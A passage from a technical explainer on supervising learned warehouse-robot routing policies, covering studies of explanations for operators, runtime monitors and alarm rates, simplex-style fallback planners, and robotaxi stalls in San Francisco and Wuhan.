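| Unnecessary changes, on average | 5.24 | 1.33 |
| Missions that ended with an error left | 100% | 75% |
| Correct judgments before explanations | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| Correct judgments after explanations | 22.7% | 18.2% |

People with CE-MRS corrected twice as many errors as those without it, mainly because its explanations showed the data containing the errors. The groups did not differ significantly in correcting wrong speeds, which people could also spot from longer travel times in the tables.

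The last row is worrying because participants were often wrong about whether the plan was correct after they had finished working on it, whichever explanations they had read. The scores before and after are not directly comparable, since people first judged the original plan and then their own edited version. But fixing some of the errors may have convinced people that they had fixed them all. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations made this better or worse.

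All the planted errors were in the data and the planner worked properly, so an explanation that displayed the planner's inputs was well suited to finding those errors. A learned policy can produce a poor route even when the data is correct, and the study did not test whether people would notice that.

Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019), in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, did compare explanations with none. Their 35 participants played a computer game, steering one vehicle across a grid with eight automated ones. Written rules gave right of way based on properties such as rank. Players lost fuel with every step, with every collision and as time passed, and their score was the fuel they had left. Each person played one round with explanatory hints and one without. A hint gave the rule that decided a conflict and a rule it had overridden.

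The researchers gave different groups two, four or nine rules. With nine rules, the hints raised scores, and they reduced collisions significantly more than they did for players with simpler rules. With two rules, players scored better without the hints, and six of the 11 players in that group said the hints were not useful. Operators might likewise do better without an explanation when the reason is obvious, such as when a robot stops behind another.

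These results do not carry over directly to a learned policy. The automated vehicles followed written rules, so each hint gave the true reason for a decision. A neural network has no such rules from which a program could take a hint. The hints also told players which vehicle had priority, so players may have scored better without understanding the rules any better.

A test closer to warehouse work would show operators recordings of robots that turn away from their goals. In some recordings, the detour would be pointless or would make a jam worse. Only one of two groups of operators would see explanations. Researchers would count how many bad detours each group caught and how many good ones it stopped by mistake. Explanations that made operators accept more detours of both kinds would have increased trust without improving judgment.

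Neither study measured how many robots one person can supervise. Researchers in human-robot interaction often estimate this number, which they call fan-out, as

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1,

where neglect time is how long a robot can do without attention and interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. If each robot makes a puzzling turn every ten minutes, and the operator needs 20 seconds to read an explanation and check it, one person can follow about 31 robots. With a fleet of 120, each robot could puzzle the operator only once every 40 minutes.

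Real operators would manage fewer, because puzzling turns come in bursts. If a jam makes twelve robots back away at once, reading twelve explanations takes four minutes, or about 38 replanning cycles. A single message for the whole group, with the aisle they are clearing and the number of robots they are clearing it for, would take a fraction of that time to read.

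## How is unexpected behaviour detected while the fleet is running?

One person can follow only a few dozen robots, so software has to watch most of the fleet. A runtime monitor is a program that observes the running system and raises an alarm when a stated condition holds. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024), a survey covering tasks such as image recognition, groups external monitors by whether they analyze a network's input, internal values or output. In a fleet, a monitor can also watch the vehicles' movement, which results from the network, the planner and the collision shield acting together.

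| What the monitor watches | Example of an alarm | Earliest warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's input | An aisle is more crowded than in training | Before the network decides | Bad decisions in ordinary situations |
| The network's activations | Neurons are active in a combination that never occurred in training | Before the robots move | Bad decisions that look like good ones inside the network |
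| The plan | Many robots have no free path | Up to one planning horizon ahead | Jams that form after the horizon |
| The fleet's movement | A robot has come no closer to its goal for two minutes | After the trouble begins | Trouble that has not yet slowed any robot |

Early alarms are based on weaker evidence, because an unusual floor state may be harmless. Thirty robots that have been stopped in an aisle for five minutes are certainly a problem.

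Routing software can record whether each robot arrived, although by then the delay has already happened. Image recognition has no such clear sign of failure. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) points out that a monitor cannot compare the network's answer with the truth, because nobody has labeled the new images. It has to use indirect signs, such as a second sensor, physical laws, consistency over time or the network's internal values.

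### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is a situation unlike those in the policy's training data. A simple monitor for such inputs records the usual range of each quantity in training, such as the number of robots in an aisle, and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside it. If the range is three standard deviations either side of the average, a normally distributed quantity stays inside it 99.7% of the time. But a monitor that tracks 50 such quantities, all unrelated, would raise a false alarm in about 13% of ordinary cycles.

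Separate ranges also miss unusual combinations. Suppose the number of robots in an aisle and their average wait usually rise and fall together, with a correlation r of 0.9. Let a and b be their distances from average, in standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance D takes the correlation into account:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

A busy aisle with long waits (a = 2, b = 2) has a distance of 2.1. A quiet aisle with equally long waits (a = −2, b = 2) has a distance of 8.9, although a and b are each well within their own ranges. Something other than traffic, such as a dropped box, may be holding up the robots in the quiet aisle.

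An input monitor for RL-RH-PP would not detect the box if it checked only the shortest paths that the network receives, because these stay the same until someone marks the blocked cell on the map. It would also need data such as waiting times.

### Activation patterns

Other monitors check whether the network is processing a new input in a familiar way. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built one for image classifiers with ReLU neurons, which are either "on" (above zero) or "off":

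1. After training, run the training images through the network again.
2. For each image that the network classifies correctly, record which neurons in a layer near the output are on and which are off.
3. Keep a separate set of these patterns for each class, such as "stop sign".
4. Add every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ neurons.
5. In operation, look up the new image's pattern in the set for the class that the network chose, and raise an alarm if it is not there.

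If a layer has three neurons and the only recorded pattern is 001, then γ = 0 accepts only 001, while γ = 1 also accepts 101, 011 and 000. A larger γ gives fewer alarms but accepts patterns that never occurred in training. The program stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact structure whose lookup time grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In practice this works for up to about 200 neurons, so in larger layers engineers monitor only the neurons that most influence the output.

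Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a network that recognized German traffic signs. They monitored only the stop sign, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer.

| γ | Ordinary images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network misclassified | Counts that fit these percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 8 of 79 |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 7 of 36 |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 7 of 17 |
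| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 6 of 11 |

With γ = 3, the monitor flagged 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. All the percentages in the table fit a test set of 240 images, so this result probably comes from 11 alarms, six of them for real errors. With so few alarms, the true share of real errors could plausibly be from 23% to 83%.

The second test, on handwritten digits, also shows roughly how many errors the monitor missed. The network misclassified 1.19% of the images. With γ = 2, the monitor flagged 0.6% of the images, and 31.66% of these were errors. These flagged errors were 0.19% of all images, so the monitor caught only about 16% of the network's errors. With γ = 0 it caught about 69%, but it flagged nearly 13 times as many images.

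These networks were small even by 2018 standards. Researchers have since developed the method further, for example by replacing the decision diagram with a parallel search on a graphics processor.

To apply this monitor to routing, engineers must decide which patterns to record, because a priority order has no correct label. They could record only the cycles whose plans needed no repair, but on the Symbotic-style map with 120 robots, that would leave just 3% of them. A monitor with so few examples would flag many ordinary decisions. If the policy learned by imitation, engineers could record the moves that matched the original planner's.

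*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) uses a simpler rule to detect compromised software agents. It averages the activations from normal runs and measures how far each agent's activations are from that average. For a fleet, this would give one score per robot. However, a single average might fit poorly, because robots driving freely and robots in a queue could both be normal and still produce very different activations.

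### Improbable next states

A transition monitor checks whether an action's result matches what happened in training. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, developed one for a program that defends a simulated computer network. They recorded 10,000 training episodes of 100 steps against each of two kinds of attacker. The monitor stores which states followed each combination of state and action, and how often. In operation, it raises an alarm if the next state never followed the current state and action in training, or if its probability is no higher than a threshold ρ.

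The number of alarms depended very strongly on the threshold. The table shows how many of the 1,000 test episodes had at least one alarm.

| Threshold ρ | Attacker that explores the network | Attacker that goes straight to its target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A threshold of zero flags only transitions that never occurred in training. The paper's definition suggests that a transition's probability is its share of all recorded transitions, of which there are one million per attacker. A threshold of 0.00001 would then also flag any transition that occurred ten times or fewer. Each of these is rare, but there are so many different ones that almost every episode contains at least one. With the threshold at zero, the monitor detected a change of attacker at the next step.

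A warehouse has far too many floor states for such a table, because the exact arrangement of 120 robots almost never repeats. Engineers could record local transitions instead. For example, "the robot received a command to drive forward, the next cell was free, and the robot did not move" could indicate a failing motor. But if the training data came from a simulator without delays, it would not contain this transition. On a real floor where each of 120 robots had a 1% chance of falling behind at each step, the monitor would then raise an average of 1.2 alarms per step for ordinary delays.

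### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should be judged by how many of the network's errors it catches. Some monitors instead flag inputs unlike those in training, but the paper argues that a network often does well on unfamiliar inputs or badly on familiar ones.

Researchers tested what a perfect detector of unfamiliar images could achieve. They could simulate one because they had put together the test images themselves and knew which came from outside the training distribution. Pairing each of two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images gave them 54 scenarios. Some sets showed new kinds of objects, others showed familiar objects with altered brightness, blur or resolution, and the rest contained changes designed to fool the network.

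In most scenarios, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some ordinary images. It missed more errors when images were altered or manipulated than when they showed new kinds of objects.

The detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a moderate increase in brightness lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. Rejecting every brightened image would have discarded about four correct answers for each error it caught.

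Routing networks also vary in how well they handle unfamiliar problems. *Prompt Learning for Generalized Vehicle Routing* (2024) warns that the performance of most neural routing methods could deteriorate dramatically on such problems. But in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025), routes were 4.53% worse than the best ones on vehicle-routing problems like those in training, and only 5.12% worse when customers were in unfamiliar clusters, where every route was still valid. An alarm for each clustered problem would therefore have been almost useless.

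In a warehouse, failures under familiar conditions may matter more than unfamiliar conditions. For example, a floor with 120 robots can jam even if the policy was trained with 120 robots.

Monitors are also hard to rank, because their performance depends on the kind of disturbance. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 monitors on a network for handwritten digits. A score of 100 means that a monitor separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones perfectly, and 50 is no better than guessing. GradNorm had the best score on images with added noise (89) and the worst on images with inverted colors (0), where it rated every inverted image as more familiar than every ordinary one.

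Engineers choosing a monitor for a fleet should start from the failures they want to catch. For instance, they could define a failure as a jam within the next five minutes, then simulate blocked aisles, late robots and sudden peaks in demand. For each monitor, they would record the jams it caught, the false alarms per day and the minutes of warning. They should also test the monitors on ordinary shifts, since some jams start in familiar traffic.

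Leaving bad decisions out of the data that defines normal behavior also helps. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified training images from one monitor's data, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with no clear increase in false alarms. The gain is small, but the filtering adds no work during operation.

### Watching the plan

Plan monitors use results that the planner already produces, so they work with any type of network. One example is the repair rate, the share of cycles in which the winning plan still contains conflicts. Tests of RL-RH-PP showed that the normal rate depends on the floor. If 97% of plans normally need repair, the rate can barely rise, so the number of inserted waits is a better measure.

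Even with a lower normal rate, a change takes time to confirm. Suppose the share of plans needing repair rises from its normal 60% to 80%. Over 20 cycles, that means 16 repairs instead of 12, which could be chance. Over 100 cycles, it means 80 instead of 60, which is about four standard deviations above normal if the cycles are independent. At one cycle every 6.25 seconds, collecting 100 cycles takes more than ten minutes.

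The plan-change rate is 1 − S, where S is the share of planned positions that stay the same after a replanning cycle. A sudden rise may mean that the planner keeps switching between two solutions. A sudden fall can be just as serious, because a plan that keeps every robot waiting in a jam does not change from one cycle to the next. An alarm should therefore have both an upper and a lower limit.

Policies that sample randomly need wider limits. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis that presents the failure monitor Sentinel, notes that actions sampled from some learned policies vary greatly from one step to the next. Much of the change between RL-RH-PP's plans could also come from random sampling, so engineers would have to measure that variation before setting the limits.

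A monitor can also compare the learned plan with one from a reference planner. Comparing individual moves makes little sense, because different routes can be equally good. With RL-RH-PP, engineers could instead add the "farthest first" order to the network's five candidates and compare the costs of the resulting plans. If "farthest first" gave the lowest cost much more often than usual, the network might be performing poorly. The sixth order would lengthen each cycle by up to about a fifth.

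This comparison covers only the next 20 steps, so the simple rule can look better when the network sends robots away from their goals to prevent a later jam. Engineers should check whether floors where the rule often scores better become slower afterward.

### Watching who waits for whom

A movement monitor can detect some deadlocks by building a graph with one node per robot. An arrow from A to B means A is waiting to enter B's cell. In the earlier example of four robots in a two-by-two block, the arrows form a cycle, A → B → C → D → A.

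If every robot waits for at most one other, the program follows the arrows from each robot until they end or reach a robot it has already visited. It needs to visit each robot only once, so the check takes very little computing even for thousands of robots.

A cycle seen once may not last, since the next plan can send one of the robots elsewhere. An alarm could therefore require the same cycle to last for three replanning periods, or about 19 seconds at 6.25 seconds each. The graph also shows which robot is holding up a queue. If twelve robots wait in a line behind one that has broken down, their arrows form no cycle, but they all lead to the broken-down robot.

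The graph misses livelock, because robots that keep moving may not be waiting for anyone. A progress timer can catch it. The timer tracks the length of a robot's shortest path to its goal, ignoring other robots. It restarts whenever that length falls below its lowest value since the robot received the goal, and it raises an alarm after B steps without a new low. Driving back and forth between the same two cells does not restart the timer.

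Short time limits would flag useful detours. In the invented example where robot R backs into a bay to let Q pass, R gets no closer to its goal than where it started until step 6, so a five-step limit would raise a false alarm. Even the longest pause in Choe's large warehouse test would not have triggered a limit above 207 steps, but at 1.25 seconds per step, a stuck robot would go undetected for more than four minutes.

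Timers are especially useful when only a few robots are failing. On Choe's Berlin map, a small share of agents never completed a task, and a monitor that measured only throughput would not have detected the problem.

### Which monitors researchers have tried on routing

The published tests on routing mostly concern deadlock and livelock, and they come from simulation. Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, use a monitor inside the planner itself. Their system, LaGAT, combines a learned policy with the search method LaCAM. It flags an agent that meets all of these conditions:

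- it has not reached its goal;
- it is in the same cell as a few steps earlier;
- the same agents occupy the same neighboring cells as before.

The planner then goes back to the earlier state and replaces the network's preferences for that agent with distance-based ones. The check usually looks back fewer than three steps, so it can miss longer loops. It would also flag a robot that waits briefly beside the same neighbors. Such false flags do little harm during a search, because no robot has moved yet, but they would be a nuisance if the check were used to alert operators.

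Removing the check made LaGAT's solutions considerably worse on crowded maps. Jain and colleagues recommend the system for small, crowded maps (about 20 by 20 cells) with many obstacles. The tests used the one-shot problem, in which agents receive no new goals.

*LLMDR* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to detect and help resolve deadlocks. It simulates a learned policy for 16 steps and picks out the agents that do not reach their goals, along with others nearby. The language model receives these agents' positions for the first four steps and identifies which agents are standing still or wandering. If it finds a deadlock, it chooses a strategy for resolving it, which PIBT turns into collision-free moves.

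On a warehouse map with 64 agents, this raised the share of problems solved within 512 steps from 1% to 83% for one learned policy and from 14% to 74% for another. With four agents, both policies already solved 99% of problems. The results measure detection and resolution together, so they do not show how many deadlocks the language model missed. Some of the improvement may also come from PIBT, which can clear a deadlock regardless of which program detects it.

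*Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a similar test for robots that move freely instead of on a grid. The framework checks for robots that have stopped making progress or are blocking each other, and calls a conventional planner for the area around them.

*Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Vehicle Perception Systems under Imperfect Communication* (Bastola, Wang and Razi, 2025) describes a way to detect abnormal driving by sharing information between nearby vehicles. The paper reports better results than standard methods, even when some connections fail. Its data are 90,000 trajectories from a rule-based program, and they cover how vehicles drive, not how a dispatcher routes them.

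No one appears to have published a test of an activation-pattern monitor or a transition monitor on a fleet-routing policy, so engineers who want to use one would have to measure its error rates themselves.

### Detecting a slow decline

A fleet can lose throughput gradually, without any one minute looking abnormal. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects this by adding up small shortfalls until they amount to strong evidence of a decline.

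Suppose a fleet normally completes 200 tasks per minute, with a standard deviation of 20, and the operator wants to detect a drop to 180. The test uses a reference value halfway between the two, 190. After each minute with xₜ completed tasks, the program computes

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + 190 − xₜ),

and raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds 100. Good minutes lower the sum, but never below zero, so a good morning cannot hide a bad afternoon. In this example, the slowdown begins in minute 4:

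| Minute | Tasks completed | 190 − tasks | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | −15 | 0 |
| 2 | 186 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 212 | −22 | 0 |
| 4 | 178 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 191 | −1 | 11 |
| 6 | 165 | 25 | 36 |
| 7 | 184 | 6 | 42 |
| 8 | 170 | 20 | 62 |
| 9 | 188 | 2 | 64 |
| 10 | 172 | 18 | 82 |
| 11 | 181 | 9 | 91 |
| 12 | 176 | 14 | 105, alarm |

The alarm comes in the ninth minute of the slowdown. Even the worst single reading, 165, is not unusual, since a normal fleet has a minute that slow about once every 25 minutes.

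If readings are independent and normally distributed, this test detects a drop to 180 after about 10 minutes on average and raises a false alarm about every 16 hours. Raising the limit from 100 to 160 increases the average delay to 16 minutes but reduces false alarms to about one every 13 days. A test that raises an alarm whenever a single minute falls below 140 tasks would take 44 minutes on average to detect the same drop and would raise a false alarm about every 12 hours.

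Crowded minutes tend to follow one another, so real readings are not independent and false alarms would be more frequent than expected from these figures. Throughput also falls when customers order less, so the program should use the difference between throughput and a demand-based forecast, or a measure such as the share of travel time that robots lose to delays caused by other robots.

Research on cooperative learning agents shows the same trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two simulated agents, one of which told the other which landmark to approach, and changed which landmark earned the reward after 20,000 episodes. Their detector, PPR, averages the reward over the last eight episodes, measures how abruptly that average changes, and tests whether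 the latest values differ statistically from earlier ones. The table compares PPR with two simpler versions, using results averaged over three runs.

| Detector | Alarms before the change | Episodes from the change to the next alarm |
|---|---|---|
| PPR | 10.7 | 251 |
| Averaged reward only | 298 | 104 |
| Raw reward | 0 | 18,424 (detected in one run of three) |

The version with averaged rewards had a shorter delay than PPR, at 104 episodes, but this is no evidence that it detected the change. It had been raising an alarm about every 67 episodes before anything changed, so an alarm within 104 episodes would be expected even if the change had no effect on it. PPR had raised an alarm only about every 1,870 episodes before the change, so its delay of 251 episodes suggests that it did respond. Changing the colors of the landmarks instead gave similar results.

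The agents were still learning during these tests, so some of the early alarms may reflect real changes in their behavior. A trained fleet policy stays fixed, which should make its rewards steadier. But a delay of 251 episodes would last more than four hours if each episode were a minute of warehouse work.

### Predicting a missed deadline

Temporal logic is a formal language for properties that involve time. An operator could require every robot to arrive within 300 seconds of receiving a goal:

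always (new goal for robot i → within 300 seconds, robot i arrives).

A monitor can check this rule automatically from the log, but an ordinary one cannot report a violation until the 300 seconds are over. A predictive monitor forecasts the arrival time and raises an alarm earlier, but it needs an estimate of how reliable the forecast is.

Conformal prediction is a way to derive a safety margin from past errors. Take n earlier trips and compute, for each one, the actual travel time minus the forecast. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the acceptable failure rate is δ, the margin q is the error at position

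(n + 1)(1 − δ),

rounded up. With 99 trips and δ = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. Suppose it is 40 seconds. A robot with a forecast of 250 seconds raises no alarm, because 250 + 40 is below 300. A robot with a forecast of 270 seconds does.

If new trips resemble the earlier ones, at most 5% of all trips will be late without an alarm. This holds for any forecasting model, though a poor one leads to a large margin and many false alarms.

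A limit of 5% is too loose for a large fleet. At RL-RH-PP's simulated rate on the Amazon-style map, 120 robots would complete about 265,000 tasks a day, so more than 13,000 trips a day could be late without warning. Lowering the limit, δ, to 0.01% would reduce this to about 26, but the method would then need at least 9,999 earlier trips. The fleet would complete that many in less than an hour, but all in similar traffic, so engineers should sample them from many different days.

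The guarantee can fail when traffic changes, which is when operators most need the alarm. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) addresses conditions that differ from those in the calibration data. Such methods generally use a larger margin, which protects against change but causes more false alarms.

### How many alarms a fleet would produce

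A false-alarm rate that looks low in an experiment can be overwhelming in a fleet that replans ten times a second. If a monitor flagged 4.58% of cycles, as the activation-pattern monitor did with stop-sign images, then 864,000 cycles a day would produce

0.0458 × 864,000 ≈ 39,600 alarms a day,

or one every 2.2 seconds. If each took 20 seconds to check, the warehouse would need more than nine people checking alarms at every hour of the day.

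Checking each robot separately would raise alarms more often than checking the fleet as a whole. If each of 120 robots were flagged independently in 4.58% of cycles, at least one would be flagged in 99.6% of cycles. Replanning less often reduces the number of alarms, but even with one cycle every 6.25 seconds, a fleet-wide check with a 4.58% alarm rate would raise about 630 alarms a day.

Most of these alarms would probably be false. More than half of the alarms in the stop-sign test were for real errors, but errors were fairly common there. If only ten cycles a day led to serious trouble and the monitor caught them all, about one alarm in 4,000 would be useful. To limit false alarms to ten a day, the monitor could flag no more than about 0.001% of ordinary cycles.

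Aggregation reduces the load by combining many flags into one alarm. Suppose the program divides the day into blocks of 100 cycles, or ten seconds each, and raises an alarm only if it flags at least 15 cycles in a block. An ordinary block would contain 4.58 flags on average. If flags were independent, 15 or more would occur by chance in about one block in 20,000, or about once every two days.

But successive cycles are not independent. A robot that needs 1.25 seconds to cross a cell covers less than a tenth of a cell in 100 milliseconds, so the network receives almost the same input each time. In the extreme case, an unusual floor state would make the monitor flag all 100 cycles in a block or none, and aggregation would leave about 400 alarms a day. The real number should lie between these two results, and engineers can find it by running the monitor on recordings from the site.

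Waiting for more evidence also delays the alarm. If trouble starts early in a block but raises flags in only some of the cycles, the block may end with slightly fewer than 15 flags. The alarm is then delayed until the next block and can come almost 20 seconds after the trouble began. In that time a robot can drive about 15 cells, far enough to enter an aisle that has already jammed. Longer blocks would reduce false alarms further, but more robots would join the jam before the alarm.

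The best delay before an alarm therefore depends on what the monitor has detected. A cycle of waiting robots that has lasted through three replans justifies an immediate alarm, because those robots are unlikely to free themselves. Unfamiliar activations are much weaker evidence of a problem, so the program could log them and alert the operator only if the repair rate or the number of overdue robots also rises.

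## What should happen after an alarm?

An alarm can lead to several responses, including a switch to a fallback planner, a simpler and better understood planner that takes over when operators do not trust the learned policy. Each response is safe only under certain conditions, and some can turn a small problem into a jam.

| Response | What it needs to be safe | How it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
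| Stop one vehicle | Vehicles behind it can stop in time, and the planner marks its cell as blocked | It closes a one-lane aisle |
| Close an area | Vehicles inside can get out, and other routes have spare capacity | Diverted traffic jams the next aisle |
| Keep the current plan | The plan has no conflicts, and its map is still correct | The plan runs out while robots are in an aisle |
| Switch to a fallback planner | It can start from the current positions and handle the current number of vehicles | It cannot clear the jam it takes over |
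| Stop the fleet | Standing still is safe wherever the vehicles are | Stopped vehicles block one another and other traffic |
| Call a person | Somebody is free, and the vehicle can wait safely for an answer | Requests come in faster than people can answer |

A program should close an area in two steps. It should first forbid entry and let the robots inside leave, then mark the cells as blocked. If it blocks all the cells at once, the planner may find no path for the robots still inside. Closing an area also diverts traffic to the other aisles. If two parallel aisles each run at 60% of capacity, closing one leaves the other with 120% of the traffic it can carry.

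With RL-RH-PP's default settings, the fleet can keep its current plan for only about 19 seconds, if a step takes 1.25 seconds. Doing so is also a poor response to a dropped box, because the old routes may lead into it.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Control engineers have a standard design, called the simplex architecture, for taking control away from a program they do not trust. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the original version, which was then about 20 years old. An advanced controller normally runs the system, a baseline controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, but not the advanced controller, which in a fleet would be the learned policy.

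The decision module has to act before the baseline controller runs out of options. Let R be the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. The module allows the advanced controller's action u in state x only if

Reach(x, u, Δt) ⊆ R,

where the left side contains every state that the system could reach before the next check, Δt later. If the system starts in R, this rule keeps it there until the next check, so the baseline controller can always still recover.

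For example, a robot driving at 2 meters per second that brakes at 1 meter per second squared needs 2 meters to stop. If the module checks twice a second, the robot covers another meter between checks, so the module must brake as soon as the gap to an obstacle is below 3 meters. A module that waited for the gap to fall below 2 meters could measure 2.1 meters at one check and 1.1 at the next, which is too short to stop in.

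Some systems do not need a baseline controller that engineers have proved safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs that can return at any time to the last trajectory they computed and found safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) also replace the advance proof with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the baseline. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

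A warehouse could do something similar by accepting a new plan only if it has no conflicts and ends with every robot parked outside the aisles. If a new plan failed the check, the robots would follow the old one until they were parked. RL-RH-PP's 20-step plans would probably be too short for this, since many robots need longer to reach a parking place.

The original simplex architecture assumes a single vehicle or one central controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent its own copy. The paper includes a proof that if every local copy preserves safety, the whole system is safe. Its case studies cover flocking with collision avoidance, ground rovers driving through waypoints, and a small power grid. This version would suit a policy like Choe's, in which each agent picks its own move, better than it would suit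 RL-RH-PP, which already has a central planner.

The guarantee concerns safety, not arrival, so it does not rule out deadlock.

### A fallback inherits the traffic

R is easy to find for collisions on a grid, because robots that stop cannot collide. It is much harder to work out for jams, where it consists of the floor states that the fallback planner can still clear.

Suppose an area of the floor holds n robots, eight more arrive every minute, and the fallback planner can move 14 − 0.2n robots out per minute, since crowding slows it down. The number of robots then changes by

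8 − (14 − 0.2n) = 0.2(n − 30)

per minute. If the fallback takes over with 25 robots in the area, it empties the area in about nine minutes. If it takes over with 35, the crowd keeps growing, although the planner and the floor are the same. If the learned policy adds two robots a minute and confirming an alarm takes three minutes, a monitor that reacts at 18 robots hands over 24, which the fallback can clear. One that reacts at 28 hands over 34, which it cannot.

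Sending fewer robots into the area also helps. With four arrivals a minute instead of eight, the fallback can recover whenever the area holds fewer than 50 robots. An operator should therefore consider holding back new tasks when switching planners.

The table compares the throughput of several possible fallbacks with that of RL-RH-PP in Zheng and colleagues' tests with 120 robots.

| Fallback | Amazon-style map | Symbotic-style map | Computing time |
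|---|---|---|---|
| WPPL | 92% | 89% | 1.00 s |
| Five random orders | 85% | 73% | 0.95–0.96 s |
| Farthest first | 69% | 87% | 0.43–0.48 s |
| PIBT | 63% | 24% | 0.21–0.27 s |
| RH-PBS | 13% | 16% | 1.00 s |

PIBT is fast but cannot handle 120 robots well on the Symbotic-style map. It completed about 320 tasks with 120 robots and 477 with 60, its best result. So parking half the fleet would raise its output by about half, if the warehouse had room for the parked robots.

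These runs did not begin in a jam, so they show what each planner can sustain but not whether it can clear a jam left by another planner. Zheng and colleagues tested such a handover in only one experiment, where the learned policy took over a congested floor from random orders at cycle 30. Task completion began to recover around cycle 45, about a minute and a half later at 1.25 seconds per step, although the network had not been explicitly trained to clear jams.

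The result supports switching from a simpler planner to the learned policy when the planner fails, but an operator who distrusts the network needs to switch from the policy to the planner. The test also covers only one simulated environment, so it doesn't give a success rate. Going back to random orders on that floor looks risky, since random orders caused the congestion.

Engineers could test the opposite switch by saving floor states from simulations in which the learned policy is failing, starting the fallback from each one, and counting how many it clears within ten minutes. Grouping the results by how crowded the floor was would give a rough estimate of R.

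### When stopped vehicles become the obstacle

Two robotaxi incidents show how stopping can go wrong for a whole fleet, even though it seems the safest response. Neither incident appears to have started with a routing decision, but an alarm about routing could trigger the same responses.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for the answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale.

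Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. Waymo also reported that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

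The calls for help also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers called it 31 times, Mary Ellen Carroll of the city's emergency department said, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One emergency crew waited 53 minutes on hold. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that officials at a city hearing showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind stopped cars. The total effect on emergency services is uncertain, and the city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the commission that it is difficult to measure.

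Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars send requests less often.

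Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. A post from Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, points out that clearing such gridlock may require releasing particular cars first, which is hard if remote workers handle each car separately. A warehouse operator has the same problem when restarting a stopped fleet. A record of which robot is waiting for which would help the operator find the robots at the front of each queue, which have to move first.

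On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan because of a "system malfunction", according to a preliminary police investigation reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The police reported no injuries. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger spent nearly two hours in a car on an elevated road, and his calls for help kept disconnecting, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*.

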